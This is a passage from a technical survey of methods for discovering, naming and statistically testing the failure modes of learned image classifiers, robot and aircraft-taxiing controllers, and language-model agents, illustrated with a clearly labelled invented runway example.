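*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure modes of language models. It clusters the failures and picks about three near the centre of each cluster and several at its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar test that the tested model passed. A language model then writes a description of the cluster from all these examples, using the central failures to identify the common error and the pairs to find its limits. The main experiments don't isolate how much the pairs improve the descriptions, so the argument for using them is mostly theoretical.

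For the taxiing aircraft, the engineer can pair each failure with its matched success. A model given only the failures in group B might write "white markings on the pavement". If the paired successes have the same markings but a freshly painted centreline, the model has to write something like "a painted marking beside a worn centreline", which is more useful to the engineer.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the same lead author, uses a different contrast to name the failures of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. A language model describes each group of failures while seeing up to 15 of the most similar failures from other groups. The group gets a name only if the same model judges that the description covers every failure in the group and none of those from other groups.

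Two annotators each checked 30 failures, comparing each failure with its own group's description and a similar one from another group. One accepted 28 of the 30 correct descriptions and the other accepted 26, and each rejected 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The names are therefore fairly specific, but the groups are small, with 536 descriptions for 1,244 failures, and it is easier to describe two failures accurately than 120. When Huang and colleagues removed the rule that keeps groups tight, 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505, and one group contained 650 failures. Agreement on failures held out from the grouping dropped from 91.8% to 78.0%.

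Comparing a group with similar successes shows which details of a condition lead to failure, while comparing it with similar failures from other groups keeps two entries in the taxonomy from having the same name. An engineer with only a few groups can use both comparisons. Requiring a name to fit perfectly would be a mistake, because a few wrongly grouped failures would then rule out a good name for group B.

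### Explaining each failure first

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, work in the opposite order. They start from videos of failures and, without human labeling, produce a list of modes, each with a name, a short description, keywords, members and a frequency.

The method first selects frames, because a VLM can process only a limited number of images. Starting from the frame where the failure happens, it moves backwards until it reaches a frame whose CLIP embedding has a cosine similarity below a threshold τ with the last frame it kept. It keeps that frame and continues from there, then does the same forwards. For example, suppose τ = 0.9 and the failure is at frame 100. If frames 99 to 83 all have a similarity above 0.9 to frame 100 and frame 82 has 0.89, the method keeps frame 82 and compares earlier frames with it.

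Selecting frames by changes in the CLIP embedding discards long stretches in which nothing changes, but it could also skip the frame that shows the cause. For example, a stripe entering a corner of the image may barely change the embedding. For runway failures, the engineer should therefore also include the step where the steering first differs from that in the matched successful run. The engineer can leave out the frames after a runway failure, though in a car crash those frames show what hit what.

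Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM, then receives the chosen frames with a prompt to summarise the scene and the robot's behaviour, reason step by step, and give a plausible cause that the images support.

A language model, o4-mini, groups the explanations. It first rewrites the clustering prompt in several ways, because the result can depend on the wording. It then uses each version to build a taxonomy from the full set of explanations, choosing the number of groups itself. Given another prompt, it combines these taxonomies into one by merging overlapping groups and choosing common names.

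Finally, the language model compares each explanation with the list of names, descriptions and keywords, and assigns the failure to the modes that fit best, so one failure can belong to two modes. It flags failures that fit none.

### How well the method recovers a known taxonomy

Gupta and colleagues tested each stage on RoboFail, a set of robot-manipulation failures in kitchen tasks. It has 100 simulated videos and 30 real ones. Experts wrote down the cause of each failure and sorted the failures into eight modes. For this test, the VLM also received the task and the robot's list of planned actions.

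| Model that explains the failure | Simulated: judge agrees with expert | Simulated: text similarity | Real: judge agrees with expert | Real: text similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

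The judge, o4-mini, decides whether an explanation means the same as the expert's. Text similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two explanations. On the real videos, the model with the highest text similarity had one of the lowest rates of agreement with the expert. Two explanations can share most of their words but identify different problems, so similarity to a reference text is a poor test of an explanation. The judge rated Gemini's explanations well above o4-mini's, so it didn't favour its own.

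The frame selection helped, but the evidence is thin. On the simulated videos, agreement was 0.76 with frame selection and 0.66 to 0.69 when Gupta and colleagues took frames at a fixed rate. On the real videos, it was 0.57 with frame selection and at most 0.43 at a fixed rate, a difference of about four videos out of 30. Text similarity on the real videos was higher with one frame every four seconds than with frame selection.

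To compare the discovered taxonomy with the experts' one, a language model scored the similarity Sᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1, of each discovered group i to each expert mode j. Cluster precision averages the best match of each discovered group, and taxonomy coverage averages the best match of each expert mode. With L groups and N modes,

precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ and coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Suppose there are two groups and three expert modes, and the scores are (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) for one group and (0.3, 0.8, 0.2) for the other. Precision is 0.85, but coverage is only 0.63 because neither group matches the third mode. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.73.

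| Method | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic, with a language model to name the groups | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gupta and colleagues, one prompt (average of four runs) | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Gupta and colleagues, reconciled | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

BERTopic clusters text embeddings and describes each group by its typical words. It sorted the 100 simulated failures into four groups, which the language model gave names as vague as "robot task failures". It still beat language-model clustering with a single prompt. The language-model method's advantage comes from reconciling several taxonomies, so an engineer who skips this step to save money may do no better than with ordinary text clustering. Gupta and colleagues report one score for the reconciled taxonomy and don't indicate how much it varies.

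Like the purity and coverage scores of Attaoui and colleagues, these measures don't penalise duplicates, so sixteen groups, two for each expert mode, could get a perfect score. The same model, o4-mini, also built the taxonomy and graded it.

The gap was largest for assigning explanations to failure modes. The language model's assignments had a weighted F1 score of 85.53%, compared with 32.41% for assigning each explanation to the mode with the most similar embedding. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each mode and weights the modes by size. The paper doesn't explain where the reference assignments came from. Still, the gap is large enough to justify using a language model for this step, even if the groups came from image embeddings.

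The test most relevant to the taxiing aircraft used videos of collisions by a simulated office robot that steers by camera. The method found groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps, and several match failures that Chakraborty and Bansal had found by hand. The overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the causes, because a person and a VLM looking at the same images can make the same mistake.

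Gupta and colleagues also ran the method on 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses, and the resulting groups resembled a US government crash typology. They used the taxonomies to monitor robots and choose new training data. They acknowledge that a VLM may give plausible but incorrect explanations, and that the same failures can be sorted into more than one reasonable taxonomy.

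### Names made of tags

PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, describes images with tags instead of sentences. A tagging model lists what it recognises in each image, such as "black", "branch" or "hang". PRIME removes rare tags, then tries every combination of up to four tags within a class. A combination counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- At least a minimum number of images have all the tags (30 in one experiment).
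- The classifier's accuracy on those images is well below its accuracy on the class (30 percentage points in the same experiment).
- Removing any tag makes the images noticeably easier. The required gain in accuracy is 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

Accuracy on photographs of apes was 86.23% overall but 41.88% on those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Accuracy was higher on images with only one or two of the tags, so the failure mode's name should include all three.

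For a controller, failure rates replace accuracy. Suppose that the tagging model works on the invented runway and that its tags give these counts:

| Tags (invented) | Rollouts | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| marking | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| worn centreline | 900 | 126 | 14% |
| marking, worn centreline | 270 | 108 | 40% |
| marking, worn centreline, wet | 50 | 21 | 42% |

The pair "marking, worn centreline" qualifies because removing either tag lowers the failure rate by at least 25 points. Adding "wet" raises it by only 2 points, so the name should leave it out. This rule works well against the long descriptions that language models tend to write, and the engineer can apply it to any name with several parts.

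With about 100 tags per class, there are roughly four million combinations of up to four tags, so some will look like failure modes by chance. Rezaei and colleagues checked the failure modes on new images with the same tags, and accuracy dropped there too. They also generated 50 images from a caption for each of several hard and easy groups, and the classifier did worse on the hard ones.

Tags can't easily express relations. The tags "marking" and "centreline" apply equally well to a marking beside the centreline and one that crosses it. A tagging model trained on everyday photographs may also have no tag for a worn line. Starting from tags does let the engineer know what each group has in common, provided the tagging model is right.

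### Proposing hypotheses and checking them

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace tags with full phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They study networks that detect or outline objects in single images. Some of their hypotheses come from a language model that is given only the task and lists what might make it difficult. Others come from captions of image regions, which a language model combines into recurring patterns.

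A VLM then checks each hypothesis against each region. The prompt asks whether the region fits the hypothesis, and the score comes from the values z that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" before choosing one:

c = exp(z_yes) / ( exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) )

The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. To check this, it takes the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, slides a window along the list, and fits a line to the errors in each window. The steepest slope must be greater than 0.2. "Very distant cars" failed because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

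The steepest of many slopes is a risky statistic because, when the windows are small and the scores within them are nearly equal, one or two errors can produce a steep line by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. It did about as well (F1 of 0.78 against 0.77) and still worked after a correction for testing many hypotheses, so it looks safer for 400 failures.

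To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the mistakes of several networks and defined 21 patterns of detection error. Annotators then matched images to the patterns, which took 1,500 hours for detection and segmentation together. On average, 73% of the ten regions that best fit a discovered hypothesis belonged to the matching pattern, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the best method based on tags. The gap was larger for the names, where the method's 102 hypotheses had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90 against the researchers' patterns, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations had 0.36 and 0.71. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped to write the hypotheses, also judged these matches.

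Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Those hypotheses alone reached 62% on the ten-region measure, while those from captions reached 21%. Relying on general knowledge is fine for common difficulties such as darkness or occlusion, and a language model could probably propose all three groups on the invented runway without seeing an image. It is less reassuring for an unexpected failure like the aircraft's own shadow in the study by Fremont and colleagues, which somebody found by looking.

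### Names from the controller's own quantities

All of these names come from a model that has no information about how the failing network reached its output, so they can be misleading. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe a group of women whom a face classifier had misclassified. *Domino*'s naming method labeled the group "man", and another method labeled it "native".

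Konforti and colleagues avoid this by using concept bottleneck models. These are classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then compute the class from the concepts alone. Anyone can overwrite a concept and see how the class changes. If ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ is the predicted distribution over classes, the importance of concept i for an image is

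Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL( ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ ) + ĉᵢ · KL( ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The method keeps the concepts that matter most on misclassified images, clusters those images by their concept predictions, and names each cluster after the concepts that, if changed, would most alter which images belong to it.

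One test used bird photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. The classifier got about 80% of the land birds on water right, so the name "land bird on water" describes the scenes in one kind of error but doesn't fully explain the error. In one cluster of errors, CB-SLICE showed that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a property of about 94% of water birds and 5% of land birds in the data. This wrong prediction is closer to the mechanism than the background is.

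When the two parts of the bottleneck model were trained together, 83% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the true error group across four datasets, compared with 41% to 86% for *Domino*. These percentages measure the grouping, while the evidence for the names consists of examples. The method needs a bottleneck model and reliable concept labels for training.

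The taxiing controller has a small bottleneck of its own, since it uses a formula to calculate the steering angle from its estimates of crosstrack position and heading error. Suppose a stripe lies 6 metres to the right of the centreline and the controller treats it as the centreline. When the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, the controller estimates that it is 6 metres to the left, and the formula gives a steering angle of −0.74 × (−6) ≈ 4.4 degrees towards the stripe. The engineer can look for this error in the position estimates across group B. Finding it would give "the controller follows the marking" some support from the controller's own estimates, in addition to the VLM's description of the images.

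### Where the explanations go wrong

A captioning model describes whatever is in the image, including the generator's faults. When Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on images from two versions of Stable Diffusion, it returned differences in style. An engineer who compares generated failures with real runway photographs would also get differences in style, so both sets should come from the same version of the same generator.

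That only partly solves the problem, because a generator can produce more defects in some parts of its latent space than in others. A VAE tends to make blurred images, and a VLM may label the blur "fog". If "fog" is as common in the captions of successes as in those of failures, the engineer can ignore it. If it is more common among the failures, the controller may really be failing on blurred images, but the real runway might never look like that. The prompt should include "the image looks damaged or unrealistic" as a possible answer, so that the VLM can report a defect instead of labeling it as weather.

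VLMs also struggle with small details. The taxiing controller's images have only 128 pixels, so a VLM is unlikely to recognise anything in them. If the generator can produce a sharper version of the scene, the engineer should name failures from that version, while remembering that the controller never saw it.

VLMs also struggle with ordinary video when the evidence is small. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if recorded robot attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, where guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts made contact, none exceeded 0.60. Cropping the video to the relevant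 region raised the best model's score by about 2 points without any training.

Special training did not help models judge unfamiliar recordings. Guardian, a detector that Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained on more than 36,000 examples, many of them artificial failures, had correctly judged 86% of the action steps in RoboFail's real videos, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Across the sources in FailBench, where the measure was balanced accuracy, GPT-4o led with 0.69 to Guardian's 0.63. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

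The engineer already knows which rollouts failed, so a VLM doesn't have to judge that. It also doesn't have to find when each failure happened, because the simulation records can supply the moment far more accurately. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, four open models correctly identified when the failure happened in 6% to 14% of cases and chose the right category in 31% to 42%.

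The cause of the failure still has to be identified, and a model that knows a run has failed will usually offer one. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, so a detailed explanation is no sign of a correct one. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, adds that existing evaluations compare an explanation's wording with a reference or have a judge assess it, but none checks it against the information in the model's internal state.

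*ProbeAgent* suggests that reasonable explanations of agents' failures often don't hold up. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations by building new tasks that kept the supposed cause and changed everything else. For 48 of them, the error never came back. Only 20 met the standard for a recurring error, which was to reappear in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. A missing error doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because an agent may fail only some of the time.

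A quick control catches some of the invented causes. The engineer takes 100 successful rollouts, tells the VLM that they failed, and asks why. If the VLM attributes 30% of the real failures and 28% of these successes to painted markings, its explanations give almost no information about why the aircraft left the runway.

### A taxonomy entry

Gupta and colleagues' five items (name, description, keywords, members and frequency) are a good start for a taxonomy entry. An engineer who wants to repair the controller also needs to know what the name excludes, how often the condition leads to failure, and how much of the entry is still a guess. The name should state the condition, and the suspected mechanism should have its own line, because the images are much stronger evidence for the condition than for the mechanism. The entry below is for group B (cluster B in the engineer's files), and all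 its details are invented.

| Field | Entry for cluster B (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Painted marking beside a worn centreline |
| Description | A painted marking runs alongside the centreline, which is faded or broken |
| Does not cover | Markings that cross the centreline; markings beside a fresh centreline |
| Keywords | marking, stripe, worn centreline |
| Members | 120 failures, with codes, starting states and seeds |
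| Members that the description misses | 12, all with a clear centreline |
| Frequency under the prior | 120 of 400 failures (30%), or 1.2% of all rollouts |
| Failure rate when the description fits | 108 of 270 rollouts (40%), against 4% overall |
| Example images | Three central failures and three at the edge, each with the nearest success from the same starting state |
| Suspected mechanism | The controller takes the marking for the centreline |
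| Evidence for the mechanism | In 102 of the 120 failures, the position estimate is wrong in the direction this would cause |
| Names considered and dropped | "Wet runway" (adds 2 points to the failure rate); "fog" (equally common in captions of successes) |
| Source of the name | VLM and prompt version, with the name of the person who checked the images |
| Versions | Generator, controller and embedding model |
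| Status | Untested; next step is to paint over the marking and rerun all 120 rollouts |

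## Testing whether a name is true

The entry for cluster B is still marked "untested", and it may be wrong even if its description fits every image in the group. A search for failures collects only failures, so the group leaves out every matching scene that the controller handles well. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees that group will conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

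A name is a hypothesis that the controller fails more often when the named condition holds. Fresh rollouts can test this, and editing the scene can then test whether the condition causes the increase.

### The performance gap on fresh rollouts

Suppose a VLM has named group A "night" based on 400 failures. Those failures can't also confirm the name, because the VLM chose it to fit them. To test the name, the engineer runs 10,000 new codes and has an image classifier label each scene as night or day without seeing whether the rollout failed. In this invented example, 400 of the new rollouts also fail.

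| Condition (invented) | Rollouts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | 1,250 | 175 | 14% | 44% |
| Not night | 8,750 | 225 | 2.6% | 56% |

The gap between the failure rates is 11.4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√( 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,250 + 0.026 × 0.974 / 8,750 ) ≈ 0.010

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 9.5 to 13.4 points. The controller does fail more often at night.

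The name is true but incomplete, since more than half of the failures happen by day. Night also explains less than the 44% of failures that occur in night scenes. If night scenes failed only as often as the others, 32 of them would still fail, which leaves about 143 failures, or 36% of the total. "Dark" was a better name for group A, because dark scenes failed 20% of the time and accounted for half of all failures. It differs from "night" because some night scenes are well lit and some dark scenes occur at dusk.

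As with the learned rules, some false names will pass by chance if the engineer tests many. For 200 names, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 200, which widens each interval from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For "night" the interval becomes 7.8 to 15.1 points, still far from zero. Suppose 5% of 2,000 overcast rollouts fail, against 3.75% of the other 8,000. The ordinary interval for "overcast" runs from 0.2 to 2.3 points, so the name seems to hold. The corrected interval runs from −0.7 to 3.2 points, which includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance.

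Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting even one false name, which can be too strict for a list of things to investigate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank / 200, and keeps every name up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the names it keeps are false. With either method, the 200 has to include the names the engineer tried and dropped.

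A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, set a minimum size. For a classifier f, a set of images D and the subset Φ that fits the description,

Gap(f, Φ) = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ

and they call the hypothesis correct if the gap exceeds 0.2. That threshold would reject "night", because the controller's failure rate is 4% overall and 14% at night, a gap of only 10 points. When failures are rare, a ratio is more sensible, such as at least twice the overall rate, and the engineer should fix it before seeing the results. For a condition that comes in degrees, such as darkness, the engineer can also check that failures become steadily more common as it increases, as Zhang and colleagues do in *GH-ESD*.

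### Editing the condition and rerunning the loop

Night scenes may fail more often because of something that tends to come with night. The intervention test changes the condition and holds the rest fixed:

1. Take 500 day scenes in which the aircraft stayed on the runway.
2. Move each code along the night direction until the scene is a night scene. If the code changes during the rollout, apply the same edit at every step.
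3. Rerun the closed loop from the same starting state.
4. Repeat with a move of the same length in a random direction.

In the invented example, 55 of the 500 rollouts fail after the move to night and 10 after the random move, a difference of 9 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 6 to 12. The random move is needed as a comparison because the engineer chose scenes that had succeeded, some only barely, so almost any change will make a few fail.

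If the engineer changed every daytime scene to night, 11% of the 97.4% that were safe would fail, or 10.7% of all scenes. Some or all of the 2.6% that already failed by day could also fail, so the total would be between 10.7% and 13.3%. This is close to the 14% observed at night, so the edit reproduces most of the performance gap between day and night.

A random direction is a weak control in 512 dimensions because it is nearly perpendicular to every attribute a person would name and may hardly change the image. A stricter control is an edit that changes something else in the scene, such as the season, and moves the image embedding as far as the night edit does.

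The conclusion applies to everything that the edit changes. If the direction is impure and also adds headlights, the 55 failures show only that night and headlights together are dangerous. The engineer can make the two edits separately, with the other attribute held fixed:

| Edit to the same 500 safe scenes (invented) | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Darkness and headlights | 55 |
| Darkness alone | 18 |
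| Headlights alone | 14 |
| Random direction | 10 |

With these numbers, the name "night" would be misleading, and "headlights in the dark" would be better. An impure edit can also hide an effect. If the generator adds runway lights whenever it darkens a scene, and the lights help the controller, the test will underestimate the danger of darkness. An edit that shifts the centreline would invalidate the test.

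The engineer can also start with the failures and remove the condition, as Chakraborty and Bansal did when they covered the misleading strip. For cluster B, this means painting over the marking in all 120 failing rollouts. Suppose 96 then succeed, while only 9 succeed when the engineer instead paints a patch of the same size elsewhere. The marking is then necessary for most of these failures, and the 24 that still fail need another explanation.

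Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Red Teaming* that edits to real camera images can predict how a robot will perform. They used an image-editing model to change one condition at a time in a robot's starting images, for example by adding a person near the table. They also used a check worth copying, in which a VLM looked at four versions of each edit and chose the best, or rejected all four if none matched the instruction.

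They measured how far each edited image lay from normal images in the controller's own features, without rerunning the loop. They counted an image as an anomaly if its distance exceeded a threshold, set so that the share of anomalies among normal images equalled the known failure rate. The share of anomalies among edited images was then the predicted failure rate. Across twelve conditions and more than 500 trials on real robots, the predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that a change in table height would do far more harm than a person standing nearby. The change in table height cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%. The method can detect effects that large, but an effect of 9 points is within its error.

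### Planted failures with known answers

Both tests check names the engineer already has, so neither can show which failure modes are missing from the list. To check for gaps, researchers plant failures in a model and see how many a method finds.

For *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case has a classifier that does badly on a known group for one of three reasons: the group was rare in the training data, the classifier relied on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, or many of the group's labels were wrong. In some cases they simulated the classifier's predictions so that its other errors were random and the known group was the only one to find.

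*Domino* found the planted group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, *Domino*'s first proposed name was correct, or a synonym of the correct name, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on what caused the errors. The correct name was among its first ten in 49% to 57% of cases.

Plumb and colleagues made the test harder with SpotCheck, a benchmark of simple images of coloured shapes in which a classifier has to tell whether there is a square. To plant a fault, they chose a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and mislabelled every training image that had it. The trained classifiers were right on about 99% of the other images and almost none of those with the combination. Because the planted faults account for nearly all the errors, Plumb and colleagues could also count false discoveries, which are reported groups that match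 no planted fault.

A reported group matches a fault if at least 80% of the group's images belong to that fault. A method has found a fault if its matching groups together cover at least 80% of the fault's images. Plumb and colleagues ran 100 tests with these thresholds, each with one to three faults. They then planted faults in classifiers of ordinary photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

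| Method | Planted faults found, shapes | Reported groups that were false, shapes | Planted faults found, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the paper's own method, compresses the classifier's features to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a Gaussian mixture. Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Nobody can count false discoveries there, because a classifier of real photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted.

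Two of the results matter for the taxiing aircraft. The methods found a smaller share of the faults when a classifier had two or three, often because they merged several into one group. Earlier benchmarks had mostly planted only one fault per classifier. The methods were also less likely to find faults that depended on position, such as whether the square was in the upper half of the image. "A marking beside the centreline" also depends on position.

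A method's results on planted faults may not show how well it finds natural ones. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that faults caused by wrong labels may differ from natural faults. The setup also affects how hard faults are to find. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) compares a newer method with PlaneSpot on SpotCheck images with four varying features, while Plumb and colleagues used six to eight. Most methods found faults more easily when the faults involved fewer features.

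A colleague can plant a failure in the runway data with little work. They pick a harmless condition, such as a vehicle parked on the left, and mark 30% of the successful rollouts that have it as failures. The engineer then runs the procedure without knowing the condition. If no group gets a name like "vehicle on the left", the procedure would probably miss a real failure mode of that size too. This tests the grouping and the naming but not the search. To test the search as well, the colleague would have to train a copy of the controller with wrong position labels for those scenes.

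### What people conclude from the groups

Johnson and colleagues tested whether groups of errors help people form true hypotheses. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults, and used Domino and PlaneSpot to find groups of errors for five kinds of object. As a baseline, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images, described where they thought the network did badly, and marked the images that fitted their description.

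This produced 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues checked each one on a new sample, using CLIP to find photographs that resembled the description and then confirming the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching photographs for only 136 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) met the 20-point threshold.

| Source of the groups | Hypotheses that were correct | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
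| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between *Domino* and the baseline was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had the best results on SpotCheck, but its groups did not clearly help people more than random errors did.

The number of images that fitted a description hardly predicted whether the hypothesis was true (rank correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the correlation is weak because the methods favour images with errors, as in the zebra example.

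Three students described each group from the two methods. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and each gave a different description for 30%. An engineer should therefore collect several names for each group and test them all, rather than rely on one person or one VLM.

The study is small, with one network and no closed loop, but its result agrees with later work on agents by Huang and colleagues, in which few explanations held up on new tasks. Johnson and colleagues recommended tools that let people check a hypothesis as soon as they form it. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for object detectors, lets experts do this by typing a description or choosing an image, which creates a new group to examine. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that there is no standard evaluation for comparing methods and no ground truth for error groups.

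### Finding the smallest condition that fails

Johnson and colleagues dropped 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find enough photographs to test them. With a generator, an engineer can make as many new cases as a test needs and find out which parts of a long name matter.

*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image models. It starts with 758 things, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping". The search tests each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For each combination, the model generates 25 images, and a VLM checks whether they match the prompt. If fewer than 80% do, the combination counts as a failure, and the search skips every longer combination that contains it. For example, if the model can't draw a dog, the search doesn't try a jumping dog. As a result, no recorded failure contains a smaller one. For Stable Diffusion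 1.5, this pruning cut the third layer of the search, where things have two attributes, to 4.2% of its full size.

The search found 247,430 failing combinations in that model and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo. Some of these are probably noise. A combination with a true success rate of 85% will score below 80% in about one in six samples of 25. The search also counts the VLM's mistakes as failures of the image model.

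For the runway controller, the engineer could test "night", "wet" and "marking" one at a time, then in pairs, with new rollouts for each. Each combination needs more than 25 rollouts, because a controller that fails 14% of the time at night would fail only three or four times in 25, compared with an expected one failure at the overall rate. With 200 rollouts, the expected numbers are 28 and 8.

The pruning rule also assumes that an extra attribute makes the task harder. Chen and colleagues admit rare exceptions, but the taxiing aircraft is a more serious one, because the painted strip that misled the controller in the morning did no harm at night. A search that stopped at "painted strip" would miss this, so it is safer to test at least the next layer too.

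### Controller or generator

A name can pass all these tests inside the generator and still describe a failure that would never happen on a real runway. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five tools that generate images to make classifiers fail. The paper counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images, but agreed with 220 human assessors only 78% of the time. Some of the valid images no longer matched the label the tool assumed, so the classifier may have been right when the tool recorded a failure.

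Pulling codes towards the average makes the images more believable. In a style-based GAN, this is called truncation, and it replaces the intermediate code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average code and ψ is between 0 and 1. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, searched for images near the point where a classifier changes its answer, and had people check 25 for each setting. For handwritten digits, people accepted 44% without truncation and 80% at ψ = 0.6. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share rose from 52% to 68%. The accepted digits also became less varied, so an engineer who truncates to get rid of bad images may lose a rare failure mode as well.

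The most direct check uses real photographs taken in the named condition from known positions on the runway. The engineer compares the controller's position estimates for each photograph and for the generator's reconstruction of it. If both estimates are wrong, the fault is probably in the controller. If only the estimate for the reconstruction is wrong, the generator introduced the error. If only the estimate for the photograph is wrong, the generator leaves out whatever causes the error. Single images don't show whether the aircraft would recover, so the engineer still needs a few closed-loop runs outside the generator.

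Evidence from robotics suggests that generated closed loops can badly misrepresent failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, which predict a robot's next camera image from its action. They ran the same controllers from the same starting scenes in a world model and in a conventional simulator, and people labelled how each failure happened and at which stage of the task. They also ran the simulator twice to measure how much its own results varied between sets of runs. The table shows the results on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

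| Measure | Simulator against itself | Seven world models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation between controllers' success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation between controllers' failure rates at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Right direction of change when the scene changes | 95% to 100% | 26% to 76% |

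In one block-sorting task, a controller failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who built a taxonomy from DreamDojo's runs would have wrongly ranked placing failures above grasping failures.

The last row of the table is relevant to the intervention test. Zhang and colleagues picked 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a controller's success rate changed sharply in the simulator, then measured the change in each world model. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95%), the world model showed too small a change. When a bottle turned from −60° to −80°, one controller went from always succeeding to always failing in the simulator, but only two of the seven world models showed any drop, and both showed a drop of only 20 points. The 95% is probably higher than it would be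 for ordinary scene changes, because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, which an inaccurate model is likely to underestimate. Still, a condition may be dangerous in reality even if the corresponding edit in a generator causes no extra failures.

A taxiing generator has an easier task than these world models. It receives the aircraft's position from the equations of motion and only has to draw the view, while a world model also has to predict how objects move. The world models' results are therefore a reason for caution about the taxiing generator, but not an estimate of its error on the runway.

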